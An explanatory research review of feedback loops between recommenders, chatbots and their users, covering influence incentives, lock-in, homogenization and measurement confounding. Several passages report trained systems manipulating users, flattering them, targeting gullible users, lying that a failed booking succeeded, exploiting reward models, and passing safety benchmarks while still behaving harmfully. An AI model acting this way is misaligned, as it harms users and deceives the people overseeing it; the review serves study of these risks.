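These effects can oppose each other in a single case. In another example from the paper, the system chooses once at the start whether to influence the user. Without influence, every step earns 1. With influence, the first two steps earn −10 each, the third earns 9, the fourth 8, and so on downwards.

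| Horizon in steps | Total with influence | Total without influence | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −20 | 2 | No influence |
| 5 | 4 | 5 | No influence |
| 6 | 10 | 6 | Influence |
| 15 | 19 | 15 | Influence |
| 16 | 15 | 16 | No influence |

A designer could remove this incentive from a system with a horizon of ten steps by shortening the horizon to five or lengthening it to 16. But a real feed can influence users in many ways at once, each with its own thresholds. A company that lengthens the horizon to discourage clickbait may give the system an incentive to build compulsive habits in users instead.

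### Systems that are less myopic than they look

Guaranteeing that a system has a short horizon is also harder than it sounds. Krueger and colleagues tested this with a game in which an agent plays against its past self, choosing each round to cooperate or defect. Cooperating lowers the agent's score by half a point in the current round and raises it by one point in the next. An agent that maximizes only its current-round score should always defect, and a simple learner with a one-step horizon did so.

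Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a common tuning method that trains a group of agents in parallel and, at intervals, replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Agents from large groups now often cooperated, even though the reward had not changed. Each agent still optimized only one step ahead, but the selection process compared agents after their earlier choices had begun to affect their rewards. Agents that had cooperated were earning higher rewards as a result, so they were more likely to be copied.

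Even without this selection process, Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a running estimate of the reward from each action, sometimes failed the test. With its horizon set to a single step, it still cooperated 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs. An agent that cooperates now has usually cooperated in the previous round, so the estimate for the current action included reward that the earlier action had produced.

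The same researchers simulated a news recommender in which seeing an article on a topic always increased the reader's interest in that topic, and readers who disliked the top article became less likely to return. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner, but readers' interests also changed faster and further, and the audience narrowed more quickly. Among recommenders with more than 60% accuracy, those that used population-based training caused larger shifts than equally accurate ones that didn't. Below 60%, they caused smaller shifts, perhaps because weak learners couldn't exploit the incentive.

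This simulation tests whether changing the training method, while keeping the same measure of success, makes the drift larger. It can't show that news feeds change readers, because Krueger and colleagues programmed the drift into it. They also tried rotating the learners between separate environments so that no learner would benefit from its own earlier influence. This worked well in the simple game but not in the news simulation.

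Even a well-hidden incentive leaves room for accidental influence, for example through familiarity.

### Can a learner find the strategy?

Kasirzadeh and Evans tested whether an ordinary learning algorithm would discover such a strategy by trial and error. They call it "user tampering" when a recommender manipulates people's opinions as part of a policy for maximizing long-term engagement.

In their account, the system records what users click but can't observe why. Suppose two students click on the same three articles about student politics, one out of interest and the other because friends appear in the photos. The system has identical records for both, but they will respond differently to an article about national politics. Their interests affect what they click later, and the articles they see may affect those interests. A recommender can therefore earn reward by recommending articles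 that change a user's interests in ways that lead to later clicks.

Tampering is "learnable" if the system could raise its reward by changing users' preferences. The system "exploits" tampering if, in at least one situation, its recommendations differ from those the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on preferences.

In the simulation, a recommender offered each user 30 political articles, one at a time, from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. A user on the strong left started with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on an article from either of the other sources. Seeing an article from the opposing side made partisan users more likely to click on their own side's articles later, up to a 75% chance. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule loosely on research in which exposure to opposing views increased polarization.

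The recommender learned a strategy with distinct phases. For a left-wing user, it began mostly with centrist and left-wing articles, which revealed the user's leaning. In roughly the second quarter, it recommended mainly right-wing articles, although the user seldom clicked on them. It spent the second half on left-wing articles, which the user now clicked on more often. It did the reverse for right-wing users. The centrist user, whom the recommender could not polarize, mostly got centrist articles. The recommender also used this strategy on simulated users whose profiles were not used in training.

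The polarization rule made this strategy available, so the experiment shows that a standard algorithm can find it, but real people might not respond in the same way. The strategy also gained little more total reward than a simple alternative, which recommended articles at random for the first third of the session and then stuck to the source with the most clicks. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this more worrying, because repeated training runs ended in tampering although a safer policy was nearly as good. But it also means that a designer in this setting could have avoided tampering and lost little reward. Some of the alternative's reward may have come from opposing articles that it showed by chance.

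### Assistants trained on users' approval

AI assistants can learn to exploit users with hardly any planning. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models that simulated users. They retrained the model on the results of each round of conversations. The model had already had safety training and at first behaved well in nearly all conversations.

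| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Talking through a personal problem | Supporting a harmful wish, such as using drugs | To encourage the wish |
| Booking a trip when the booking tool fails | Not mentioning the failure | To claim success, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advising someone who is considering a harmful act | Later ratings from users who went ahead and enjoyed it | To leave out the risks and encourage the act |
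| Answering political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. The same happened in another family of models, Gemma 2, including a version more than three times as large.

Not all of these results involve an influence incentive. In the political questions and the personal problems, the conversation ended after one reply, and the model learned to raise its score by endorsing views or wishes that the simulated users already held, which is sycophancy. In the advice setting, it scored higher by changing what an undecided user did, which then improved the later ratings. Williams and colleagues concede that this setting is unrealistic, because users who chose the harmful act always had a good experience. The booking assistant scored higher mainly by giving people a false belief, although talking them out of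 the trip comes closer to changing what they want.

The researchers then changed the personal-problem setting so that only 2% of users were "gameable", meaning that they would reward harmful encouragement. These users' backgrounds suggested that they were gullible or depended on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. It could still identify the gameable users when their backgrounds didn't mention gullibility, as long as another cue distinguished them.

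The safeguards worked poorly. Mixing in standard safety data had little effect on the harm, even when it made up 75% of the training examples. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but no version of this filter worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the assistant from lying about the booking, but the assistant learned to talk people out of travelling instead.

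Standard tests did not reliably reveal the problem either. The trained models often scored about the same as the original on benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, and when only 2% of users were gameable, the differences disappeared. The added safety data improved the scores without making the model much safer, so a developer who relied on the scores could have been falsely reassured.

These models were small and old by current standards. The experiment also provides little evidence about long horizons. Training over as many as ten steps did not make harmful behaviour significantly more common than training over one or two, which Williams and colleagues attribute to unstable training. They expect better methods to make manipulation more effective, but they did not test this.

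### From simulated users to deployed systems

In all of these experiments, the system and its users influence each other, but programmed rules or language models simulate the users. Simulated users may be far easier to sway than real people, or may reward manipulation more consistently. Even when a real product would score higher by influencing its users, it may never learn to do so.

Williams and colleagues reply that their result requires only a small minority of users to be exploitable. That makes it harder to dismiss, since it is easy to believe that one person in 50 sometimes approves of bad advice. However, a live system would have to find that minority in much noisier feedback. Williams and colleagues also cite a study by Wen and colleagues with real human evaluators, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead people about whether factual and coding answers were correct.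 The study supports the idea that training can teach models to exploit human judges, but it concerns mistakes about facts, not changed preferences.

In 2024, Carroll and colleagues considered it an open question whether deployed recommenders discover harmful long-term strategies. Knowing that a company uses reinforcement learning isn't enough to answer it, because the outcome depends on the planning horizon, the reward and how strongly people respond.

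*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta optimized a social chatbot for engagement over 15 successive versions. The model plays user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. After the public launch, Meta compared each new version with the current one in a seven-day randomized test on live users. Seven of the eight versions tested this way increased both how regularly people engaged and how much the active users engaged, by up to 8.8% and 19.4%, respectively.

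The training was myopic, meaning that it improved one reply at a time, given a fixed conversation history. Most of the reward came from a model that predicted trained annotators' choices. Signals from users, such as whether they continued the conversation within ten minutes, helped select training examples.

One version raised its score without any such effect on users. The model that predicted annotators' choices scored this version's replies higher in 70.7% of comparisons on user conversations, an unusually high share. But when real people used it, engagement among active users fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had exploited weaknesses in the predictive model. The company now treats any rate above 65% as a warning sign.

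The weekly tests cover a longer period than this myopic training does. If a version made people more attached to the chatbot on Monday, their extra use on Friday would count in its favour. This resembles the selection process that Krueger and colleagues added to their learners, so there could be an incentive to influence users even though each training step is based on only one reply. But Nie and colleagues measured engagement, not preferences. Later versions also followed their character instructions better, with the success rate rising from 59.2% to 84.8%, so people may have just enjoyed a better product.

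Engagement can also rise when people are unhappy. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) studies chatbots that put emotional pressure on users who try to say goodbye, and considers curiosity, guilt, anger and enjoyment as reasons for staying. An angry user might send more messages to complain. A system scored on the number of messages would then score higher without having changed what the user likes.

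Some developers now train live systems on longer-term outcomes. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) describes a dialogue system trained on several kinds of user behaviour, with weight on signs of therapeutic progress so that training doesn't reward retention alone. The developers checked for reward hacking, meaning high scores earned in unintended ways, before deployment, and would have stopped the experiment if distress or complaints had risen. They acknowledge that someone could use the same method to maximize engagement without such limits.

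Outsiders can try to infer the goal that would best explain a chatbot's behaviour, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) applies this method to companion chatbots talking with vulnerable people. Replika, a companion app, consistently asked follow-up questions and offered warmth, which would fit the goal of keeping people talking and the goal of comforting them equally well. Over four weeks, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 asked distressed users fewer and fewer follow-up questions. With some kinds of distress, it increasingly set boundaries or referred people to outside help, which is hard to reconcile with simply maximizing conversation. This evidence covers how the systems respond to their users, and a goal inferred from replies may not be the one the company used in training.

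## Does the loop make people more alike or drive them apart?

A feed that gives extra weight to favourites can push two viewers with similar tastes to opposite extremes. A feed that shows everyone the same hits can make very different viewers alike. Researchers often discuss both effects under the heading of "diversity", but the word covers three separate quantities:

- variety within one person's consumption, such as how many different songs they play
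- difference between people, such as how little two listeners' histories overlap
- concentration, meaning how much of everyone's consumption goes to a few popular items or views

Most of the evidence again comes from simulations, many of which run the feedback loop in both directions with assumed human responses.

### Measures that move in opposite directions

Suppose four people each play four songs a week. Without a feed, each person plays two favourites twice each, and nobody else plays those songs. One feed gets everyone to play the same four hits once each. Another gets each person to play only their top favourite, four times.

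| | Different songs each person plays | Songs any two people share | Different songs played in total | Each song's share of all plays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feed | 2 | 0 | 8 | 12.5% |
| Feed of hits | 4 | 4 | 4 | 25% |
| Feed of favourites | 1 | 0 | 4 | 25% |

The feed of hits doubles each person's variety and removes every difference between people, while the feed of favourites halves that variety and leaves people with nothing in common. Concentration rises by the same amount in both, so a company that tracked only concentration couldn't tell the two feeds apart.

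Real systems have also moved these measures in opposite directions. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, 2020) reports an experiment with podcast recommendations on Spotify, which covered about 900,000 premium users in 17 countries according to *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024). One group got recommendations based on the music they had played, and the control group got podcasts that were popular with people of similar demographics. Personalization lowered the diversity of each person's podcast streams by 11.51% on average, but raised diversity across all users by 5.96%. Both changes are relative to a control group whose recommendations already steered people towards the same popular podcasts. The survey also reports the reverse pattern for two algorithms that recommend what similar customers chose. Each customer's purchases became more diverse, while total sales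 became less diverse. These results measure effects on consumption, not on preferences.

The term "filter bubble" mixes two of the quantities. *Filter Bubble or Homogenization?* (Anwar, Schoenebeck and Dhillon, 2024) defines the filter bubble effect as the difference between people divided by the variety within each person, both measured as variances in genre. If the difference is 4 and the variety is 8, the effect is 0.5. If the difference falls to 2 and the variety stays at 8, the effect halves, even though nobody consumes a wider range of genres than before.

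Something similar happened in their simulation of 1,000 users, where recommenders based on past consumption drew everyone towards the most common genres but hardly changed the variety of what each person consumed. Recommendations also made people more alike in an earlier simulation by Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar (2019), in *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble*, but there each person's consumption became more varied as well.

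### Recommenders that retrain on their own results

Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) showed early on why retraining matters in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*. They simulated 100 users and compared recommenders trained once with recommenders retrained at every step on choices that earlier recommendations had influenced. They paired each user with the most similar other user and measured how much the two had consumed in common. Because people with similar tastes should overlap somewhat, they compared each result with the overlap that ideal recommendations would have produced.

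When the recommender was trained only once, users' behavior overlapped slightly more than was ideal, but the excess soon faded. With repeated retraining, every method except random recommendation pushed the overlap above the ideal level, and it kept growing without making users better off. Users who benefited least from the system generally had the most excess overlap. Two methods made users about equally alike, but one spread consumption much less evenly across items, so similarity between users and concentration on certain items are separate effects here too. Users' underlying tastes never changed, even as their behavior became more alike than those tastes warranted.

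In *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) built a more realistic simulation from real histories. One dataset has 1,021 Amazon customers and 1,448 items, and the other has 366 users of the music service Last.fm and 9,254 artists. The simulation covers two years in daily steps, and each simulated person makes as many choices per day as the real person did.

For each choice, the person follows the recommender with a fixed probability, called the adoption rate, and picks one of its top 20 items. Otherwise, they choose for themselves from a pool in which 40% of the items are popular with everyone, 40% are ones they have often chosen before, and 20% are new to them. At the end of each month, the recommender retrains on the accumulated choices, and the pools change too. People's own choices therefore depend partly on earlier recommendations, which makes the feedback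 loop more complete than in Chaney and colleagues' simulation.

The researchers compared eight recommenders at adoption rates from 0 to 1. Six of them (ItemKNN, BPR, NeuMF, NGCF, SpectralCF and SGL) learn only from who chose what. The other two, DeepFM and DCN-V2, also use information about the users and items. The researchers measured unevenness with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when consumption is spread equally over items and approaches 1 when a few items get nearly all of it. The table shows how the results at the end of the two years changed as the adoption rate rose from 0 to 1.

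| Quantity | Amazon | Last.fm |
|---|---|---|
| Unevenness of one person's choices | Changed little; fell steadily with some recommenders | Fell sharply with all eight, most of all with ItemKNN |
| Concentration across all items | Generally rose; from 0.71 to 0.95 with SpectralCF | Changed little; often highest at middling adoption rates |
| Overlap between people | More than doubled with SpectralCF, BPR and DCN-V2 | Rose by about 15% at most; fell slightly with ItemKNN |

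The same recommender could make Amazon customers much more alike but barely affect Last.fm listeners. For example, in the Amazon simulation with SpectralCF, coffee, the most popular item, sold 36% more at an adoption rate of 0.8 than at 0.2, while electrical outlets sold 86.4% less. On Last.fm, the top tracks got more plays from existing listeners but gained almost no new ones. Last.fm users also had far more to choose from, so their histories overlapped less to begin with.

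The "diversity paradox" in the study's title is the finding that recommenders can widen each person's consumption while narrowing consumption across the whole group. Barlacchi and colleagues argue that the individual widening is an illusion that comes from looking only at the end of the simulation. When they held the adoption rate fixed and followed people month by month, each person's choices became steadily more uneven. A higher adoption rate made choices more even at the start but did not stop them from becoming more uneven.

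This argument has two weaknesses. The decline occurred at every adoption rate, and the simulated people often return to earlier choices even when they choose for themselves, so recommendations may not be the main cause. The measure also doesn't capture breadth, because a person's Gini coefficient covers only the items they have chosen at least once. Someone who plays a single song all week scores 0, the same as someone who plays 20 songs once each. This second weakness doesn't affect the results on concentration and overlap.

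Neither simulation includes opinions. In *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026), simulated opinions moved to extremes when the recommender ignored the diversity of its content. When it took diversity into account, opinions fluctuated and the gap between groups was smaller. That model assumes people engage with content because it matches their views, which leaves out clicks on content that enrages them.

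### One assistant that learns from everyone

Recommenders usually show different items to different people, but an assistant can give millions of people much the same answer and then learn from what they say. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) argues that this can lead to lock-in, a state in which a belief or preference is entrenched and alternatives have nearly disappeared. The paper supports this argument with a theorem, a simulation and an analysis of real ChatGPT conversations.

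In the theorem, one language model and N − 1 people estimate an unknown number. At each step, each of them gets a new, imperfect measurement of it. The model also exchanges estimates with every person, but the people don't exchange estimates with each other. λ₁ is the model's trust in each person, and λ₂ is each person's trust in the model. A trust of 0 means ignoring the other's estimate, and a trust of 1 means taking its stated confidence at face value.

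Confidence here works like a count of the measurements behind an estimate. Let p be the confidence that someone has earned from their own measurements so far, h a person's total confidence, and m the model's total confidence:

next m = p + (N − 1)λ₁h

next h = p + λ₂m

Each side mistakenly treats the other as independent evidence. A person's measurement goes into the model's estimate and comes back as the model's opinion, which the person then counts as new evidence. Every two steps, the confidence each side borrows from the other is multiplied by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂. If that product is above 1, borrowed confidence grows exponentially, while everyone's own evidence grows by only one measurement per step. New measurements soon have almost no weight, and the estimates stop changing.

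Qiu and colleagues prove that if the product is greater than 1, beliefs have zero probability of settling on the true value. If it is 1 or less, beliefs settle on the truth, although people in simulations became overconfident when it was exactly 1.

With 100 people, mutual trust of 0.1 is at the threshold, because 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1. Trust of 0.2 gives a product of 4. At that level, if everyone starts with no evidence, each person under the equations is as confident after 12 steps as if they had seen about 4,090 measurements, although the whole group, including the model, has made only 1,212. With trust of 0.05, each person is as confident as if they had seen about 16 measurements, 12 of which are their own.

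A "false" value in this theorem is any value that isn't exactly right. The frozen estimate combines many people's early measurements, so it could be very close to the truth if those were accurate. The theorem proves that the group stops learning, but it doesn't give the size of the group's error.

### The 100-agent simulation

Qiu and colleagues also used GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, to simulate 100 people and an authority they consulted. The topics came from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. One topic was whether Ruth Bader Ginsburg, a US Supreme Court justice, had failed her own ideals by not stepping down after her second cancer diagnosis. In each round, the authority received opinions from the group and gave its own. The simulated people then updated their opinions.

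On all four topics, opinions converged to about 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the Ginsburg simulation, opinions began in two opposing camps and ended near 0.9 after 200 rounds.

The instructions probably contributed to this result. They told the authority to choose one of the existing opinions and told the agents that the authority had expertise. They also required the agents to take a clear stance and forbade them to call the issue complex. No new evidence arrived during the simulation. Real users can look something up, ignore the chatbot or stay undecided.

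### Testing the lock-in assumptions

The theorem depends heavily on how trust changes as the group grows. If trust stayed fixed, a million people would cross the threshold at a mutual trust of just over 0.001, and almost any popular chatbot would cause lock-in. But a model that learns from a million people may give each of them very little weight. If their combined weight is c, then λ₁ = c/(N − 1), the product is cλ₂, and the size of the group no longer matters. If c = 1, the weight of a single fully trusted person, lock-in requires λ₂ to be above 1, meaning that people trust the model more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues accept that very large groups don't automatically meet their condition, since people tend to trust each source less as a group grows.

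The assumption that people don't talk to each other matters less. If they did talk, and treated their friends' views as independent evidence, this could only add to the double counting. Talking would help if people discovered that they had all got their view from the same chatbot and gave it less weight.

The theorem also leaves out some kinds of outside correction. Its people keep receiving sound evidence, but nothing lowers their trust in the model. An extended version allows trust to change, as long as it changes slowly and the amplification stays above 1. If a fact-check or an embarrassing mistake permanently pushed trust below the threshold, the borrowed confidence would shrink at each step, and under the same equations everyone would eventually return to the truth. Qiu and colleagues mention fact-checking and abilities that language models gain independently of humans as forces against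 lock-in, but leave open how strong these forces are.

### People who choose between models

People can pick an AI assistant that suits their views. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) describes how this could divide the models politically. If Democrats and Republicans prefer different chatbots, and each chatbot learns from its own users, the chatbots may drift apart and attract even more one-sided audiences.

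An earlier experiment provides some evidence for the first step. Among 1,884 people in the US, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose xAI's Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Anthropic's Claude, even when accurate answers earned them money.

Törnberg and colleagues tested whether feedback then separates the models by training pairs of identical models on artificial feedback based on opinion surveys. For one copy, 90% of the simulated users were Democrats and 10% were Republicans, and for the other the proportions were reversed. The researchers asked both copies 160 new questions on which the parties differ strongly. Copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B chose different answers to 40.9% of the questions, compared with 20.6% for GPT-OSS-20B and 12.1% for Mistral-7B. In all 15 training runs, the average difference was in the expected political direction.

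Gentler training reduced the divergence to 3.1% for Qwen and 3.8% for Mistral. In a test on a smaller Qwen model, the researchers gradually replaced each copy's feedback with feedback from the general population, and the divergence fell from 31.9% to 3.8%. Both copies were then learning from the same population, so the remaining 3.8% presumably reflects chance differences in training. The divergence under gentler training was about the same size, though it was measured in different models.

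A further simulation connected the two steps. It had 5,000 users who repeatedly chose between four models, with political positions running from −1 on the left to 1 on the right. Each model then moved as follows:

next position = position + 0.05 × (audience average − position) − 0.01 × position

The last term pulls the model towards the centre. If its audience is stable, the model settles at five sixths of the audience's average position. Raising the term's coefficient from 0.01 to 0.05 lowers that fraction to one half.

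In the main version, small initial differences between the models grew, and their audiences became more segregated. This growth largely disappeared when all four models learned from everyone's feedback. The main version also assumes that users care about political fit almost as much as is plausible given the human experiment. At other plausible levels, the differences sometimes grew and sometimes shrank.

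The simulated users' politics never changed. Instead, the users sorted themselves between increasingly different sources. This could later change their opinions, but the simulation doesn't include that step. Törnberg and colleagues also didn't test whether real users would respond to the differences that the training produced.

Even a single model can give Democrats and Republicans different answers. In an exploratory test, researchers trained models on balanced feedback that identified each user's party. Mistral then answered roughly 19% to 24% of new questions differently depending on the user's party, while Qwen did so for only 3% to 4%. This kind of personalization could keep everyone on the same chatbot while dividing what they read along party lines.

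### Preferences that follow the output

Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, assume that people's preferences change along with the model. In their setup, a generative model produces several candidates, users pick the ones they like, and the picks become training data for the next version. Meanwhile, the users' preference moves slightly towards the model's average output.

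If training uses only these picks, any distinct kind of output with a large enough head start will provably take over. The model ends up producing only that kind, and the preference comes to match it. Which kind takes over depends on the starting point. Mixing in enough reference data from outside the loop, such as real photographs, leads to the same outcome from any starting point.

Their main experiment used simulated users and an image generator with ten categories. When the users initially preferred airplanes, the share of airplanes rose from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds. When they initially preferred cats, cats became dominant instead. The output stayed close to even in both cases when an even mix of real images made up 90% of each training batch.

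The experiment is less informative about changing preferences than the proof is. Preferences moved only 1% of the way towards the output in each round, so the initial preference still had about 82% of its weight after 20 rounds. The experiment also falls far outside the range where the proof guarantees a single outcome. Users' picks made up 10% of the training data, but with the same settings the guarantee would apply only if they made up less than one ten-billionth. Wei and colleagues note that the guarantee rests on worst-case figures and that much larger shares can work in practice.

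This theory assumes all users share one preference, so it can't represent people growing apart. But if two communities each trained their own model this way, different head starts could lead to different winners.

### Conditions for convergence and division

Whether people converge or divide depends largely on who shares a system and whose behaviour trains it.

| Condition | Result in the models |
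|---|---|
| Everyone trusts one assistant that learns from all of them, and nobody corrects for double counting | People converge, possibly on a false belief |
| A recommender retrains on its own results and keeps promoting the same popular items | People's consumption overlaps more and becomes more concentrated |
| A feed reinforces whatever each person already leans towards | People with different starting points move apart |
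| Politically different groups choose different assistants, and each assistant learns mainly from its own users | The assistants and their audiences divide |
| Training includes enough data from outside the loop | The outside data largely determine the outcome |

The loop can also make people more alike within groups while driving the groups apart. If the 100 people from the lock-in theorem use four separate models, with 25 people on each, mutual trust of 0.1 gives a product of only 25 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.25, so nobody locks in. With trust of 0.25, the product is about 1.56, and each group settles on its own false value.

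Preventing one outcome may make the other more likely. Pooling feedback kept Törnberg and colleagues' models from drifting apart, but it also moves towards the single shared source that causes lock-in in Qiu and colleagues' theorem. Evidence from outside the loop could help with both problems, as long as the models give it enough weight and it hasn't already passed through them.

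## Why is it hard to separate AI influence from prior preference?

A recommender shows people what it predicts they already want, so people who see a lot of baking videos tend to like baking whether or not the videos affected them. This is confounding, in which a third factor, here the user's prior preference, creates a false appearance of cause and effect. It mainly affects attempts to measure the system's influence on its users, which is one direction of the feedback loop.

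### A case with no influence at all

Suppose half of a video app's users are keen on baking, half are indifferent to it, and nobody's taste ever changes. Keen users click on 80% of the baking videos they see, and indifferent users click on 20%. The app correctly classifies each user, so baking makes up 8 of every 10 videos in a keen user's feed and 2 of every 10 in an indifferent user's.

An analyst who looks only at exposure and clicks will find that people who saw six more baking videos in every ten had a click rate on those videos that was 60 percentage points higher. Each extra video appears to raise the click rate by ten points. The true effect is zero, because a keen user would click on 80% of baking videos whether the feed contained two or eight.

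These data don't allow a comparison of people who have the same taste but saw different numbers of baking videos, because every keen user saw eight and every indifferent user saw two. That comparison would be the obvious way to separate the app's influence from prior preference. The better an app sorts its users by taste, the fewer such comparisons its records allow.

Now suppose the app is less accurate and gives one user in five the wrong feed. The gap falls to 36 points because each feed now has users of both kinds. The analyst also has each user's click history from before the app began personalizing, when everyone saw the same number of baking videos. The analyst compares only users with equal numbers of early clicks, then averages the results, which gives the following.

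| Early baking videos in each click history | Apparent effect of the baking-heavy feed | True effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36 points | 0 |
| 1 | 26 points | 0 |
| 3 | 14 points | 0 |
| 10 | 2 points | 0 |

A short click history helps only partly, because a few clicks are a noisy sign of taste. A long history works well, but only if tastes are fixed. If a friend gives a sourdough starter to a user with no interest in baking, the user may search for recipes, and the app will respond with more baking videos, most of which the user clicks on. In the log, exposure rises before clicking does, as it would if the feed had created the taste. Years of earlier clicks can't correct this, because they reflect what the user wanted before the gift.

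Adjusting for past clicks can also hide real influence. If last month's feed created a user's taste, last month's clicks already reflect it, and adjusting for them removes part of the effect the analyst is trying to measure.

### How well adjustment works in practice

Advertising is a good place to test adjustment because platforms run many randomized experiments against which the adjusted estimates can be checked. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022), in *Close Enough?*, analysed 663 ad experiments on Facebook. They tried to reproduce each result without the randomized control group by comparing users who saw an ad with eligible users who happened not to see it. They adjusted for more than 5,000 features of each user, including interests and earlier responses to related campaigns.

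In the randomized experiments, the median ad increased early steps such as page views by 29%. The better of two adjustment methods gave an estimate of 83%, and the other gave 173%. For purchases, the experiments showed a 5% increase, while the two methods gave 24% and 64%. Gordon and colleagues attribute the errors more to the data than to the methods. Facebook picks ads through auctions that use detailed, constantly changing information, and platforms typically don't keep all of it.

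Adjustment did much better in *Bias and high-dimensional adjustment in observational studies of peer effects* (2017), which examined how friends' behaviour affects what people share on Facebook. Unadjusted comparisons overstated the effect by 320%. Adjusting for demographics hardly helped, but adjusting for closely related past behaviour removed 91% of the error, and a model with over 3,700 past behaviours removed more than 97%. Even thousands of variables are evidently not enough unless they include whatever determined who saw what, or something very close to it.

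Researchers can sometimes use a chance event in place of an experiment. A shopper looking at winter gloves on Amazon may click on a recommended hat, but might have searched for a hat anyway, a problem that Sharma, Hofman and Watts (2015) call correlated demand in *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data*. They looked for products whose visits surged suddenly while direct visits to the products recommended beside them stayed level. If 1,000 extra people visit the gloves and 30 of them click through to the hat, while no more people than usual look for hats directly, the recommendation probably caused about three clicks per 100 visitors.

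Sharma and colleagues studied over 4,000 products that had surges in visitors in 2013 and 2014. They estimated that at least 75% of the page visits that came through recommendations would have happened without them. People who arrive in a surge may browse differently from ordinary shoppers, so the figure may not apply to normal days. It also measures only page visits, which can change without any change in taste.

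### Preferences are never in the data

Even with a complete record of users' behaviour, researchers have to infer their preferences. This requires a choice model, a rule for how likely someone with given tastes is to choose each option. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes learning from past interactions how users' preferences change, but this method requires assuming the choice model.

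The wrong assumption can create a preference shift on paper. Under one common rule, the chance that a user picks a baking video over a travel video is

1 / (1 + e^(−d))

where d is how much stronger the pull of the baking video is. A user who picks baking 80% of the time has a d of about 1.39. But suppose the baking video is always at the top of the screen, and the top position adds 1 to its pull. Taste then accounts for only 0.39, which would give baking a 60% share on equal terms. If the app moved baking to the top last month, an analyst who ignores position would report a preference shift when only the layout had changed.

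People also engage with things they dislike. *Social media algorithms on X promote content that conflicts with your values* (Petrova, 2026) reports on research that found X's feed favours posts that conflict with users' stated values, perhaps because people reply to posts they object to. A choice model that treats a reply as a sign of liking would get these users' preferences backwards. Stray and colleagues recommend measuring what people think separately from what they do, most simply by asking them. But surveys have problems too, since in the anchoring experiments, showing people a number changed their stated ratings.

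Logs have another gap, because they record reactions only to what the system showed. Someone who never clicks on Korean cooking may dislike it or may never have seen any, and the log looks the same in both cases.

### When both groups train the same model

Randomly giving half of the users a new feed removes confounding, because chance determines who sees what. But platforms often retrain both feeds on data from everyone, so the two groups affect each other, which is called interference. Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023) call the resulting error "symbiosis bias" in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*.

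For example, suppose a new feed shows more unfamiliar videos, which directly raises engagement by 2 points. It also reveals which of those videos are good, and that knowledge would add another 4 points if everyone used the new feed, for a total gain of 6. In a half-and-half test with shared data, both groups benefit equally from the discoveries, so the difference between them is only 2 points and leaves out the gain from the feedback loop.

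Brennan and colleagues found signs of this in a live test on a large recommender, where users in a quarter of the test received a new feed that favoured recently published content. Whole countries were assigned to either the new feed or the old one. Among countries that kept the old feed, engagement with recent content rose more where viewing overlapped more with that of countries on the new feed, apparently because data from those countries had leaked into the old feed's recommendations. This is a correlation based on comparisons before and during the test, so it is weaker evidence than the randomization might suggest.

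They compared three remedies in simulations:

- Assigning clusters of similar users together, such as whole countries, reduces leakage between groups, but the clusters always overlap somewhat and the estimates are less precise.
- Training each feed only on its own group's data stops the leakage, but each feed then learns from less data and may perform worse than it would after a full launch.
- Dividing the items as well as the users separates the groups further, but also leaves each feed with fewer items to recommend.

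All three reduced the error, and the best one depended on which feeds were being compared. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) notes that complete isolation is often infeasible.

Creators who adapt to the ranking can also connect the groups, because they gradually change what is available to everyone, as Clementson argues in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* (2026). Separating the training data wouldn't prevent this, because users in both groups would still see posts by the same people.

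### Short tests and missing baselines

Many tests end before users have finished responding. In the earlier boredom example, a short test would have measured only part of the fall in watch time. *Novelty and Primacy* (2021) describes a method for detecting, even in a short experiment, whether users are still adjusting. The researchers have used it in many experiments at Microsoft and usually recommend a longer test when users are still adjusting. A longer test helps capture slow changes in users, but retraining and changes by creators may take even longer.

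Turning off an algorithmic feed doesn't return users to the preferences they would have had without it. *The Political effects of X's feed algorithms* (LaStoria, 2026) summarizes an experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues. Switching the algorithmic feed on shifted some political opinions, but switching it off had no comparable effect, partly because users kept following accounts they had found through it. If a study only switches a feed off and finds no change, the feed may have had no influence, or its influence may have persisted.

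The most fundamental problem is finding a baseline, because nobody can observe the same person both with and without the system. Randomized experiments can estimate the average effect on a group, but the control group still has to see something, and a chronological feed, a list of popular items or a feed of random items can each influence people in its own way.

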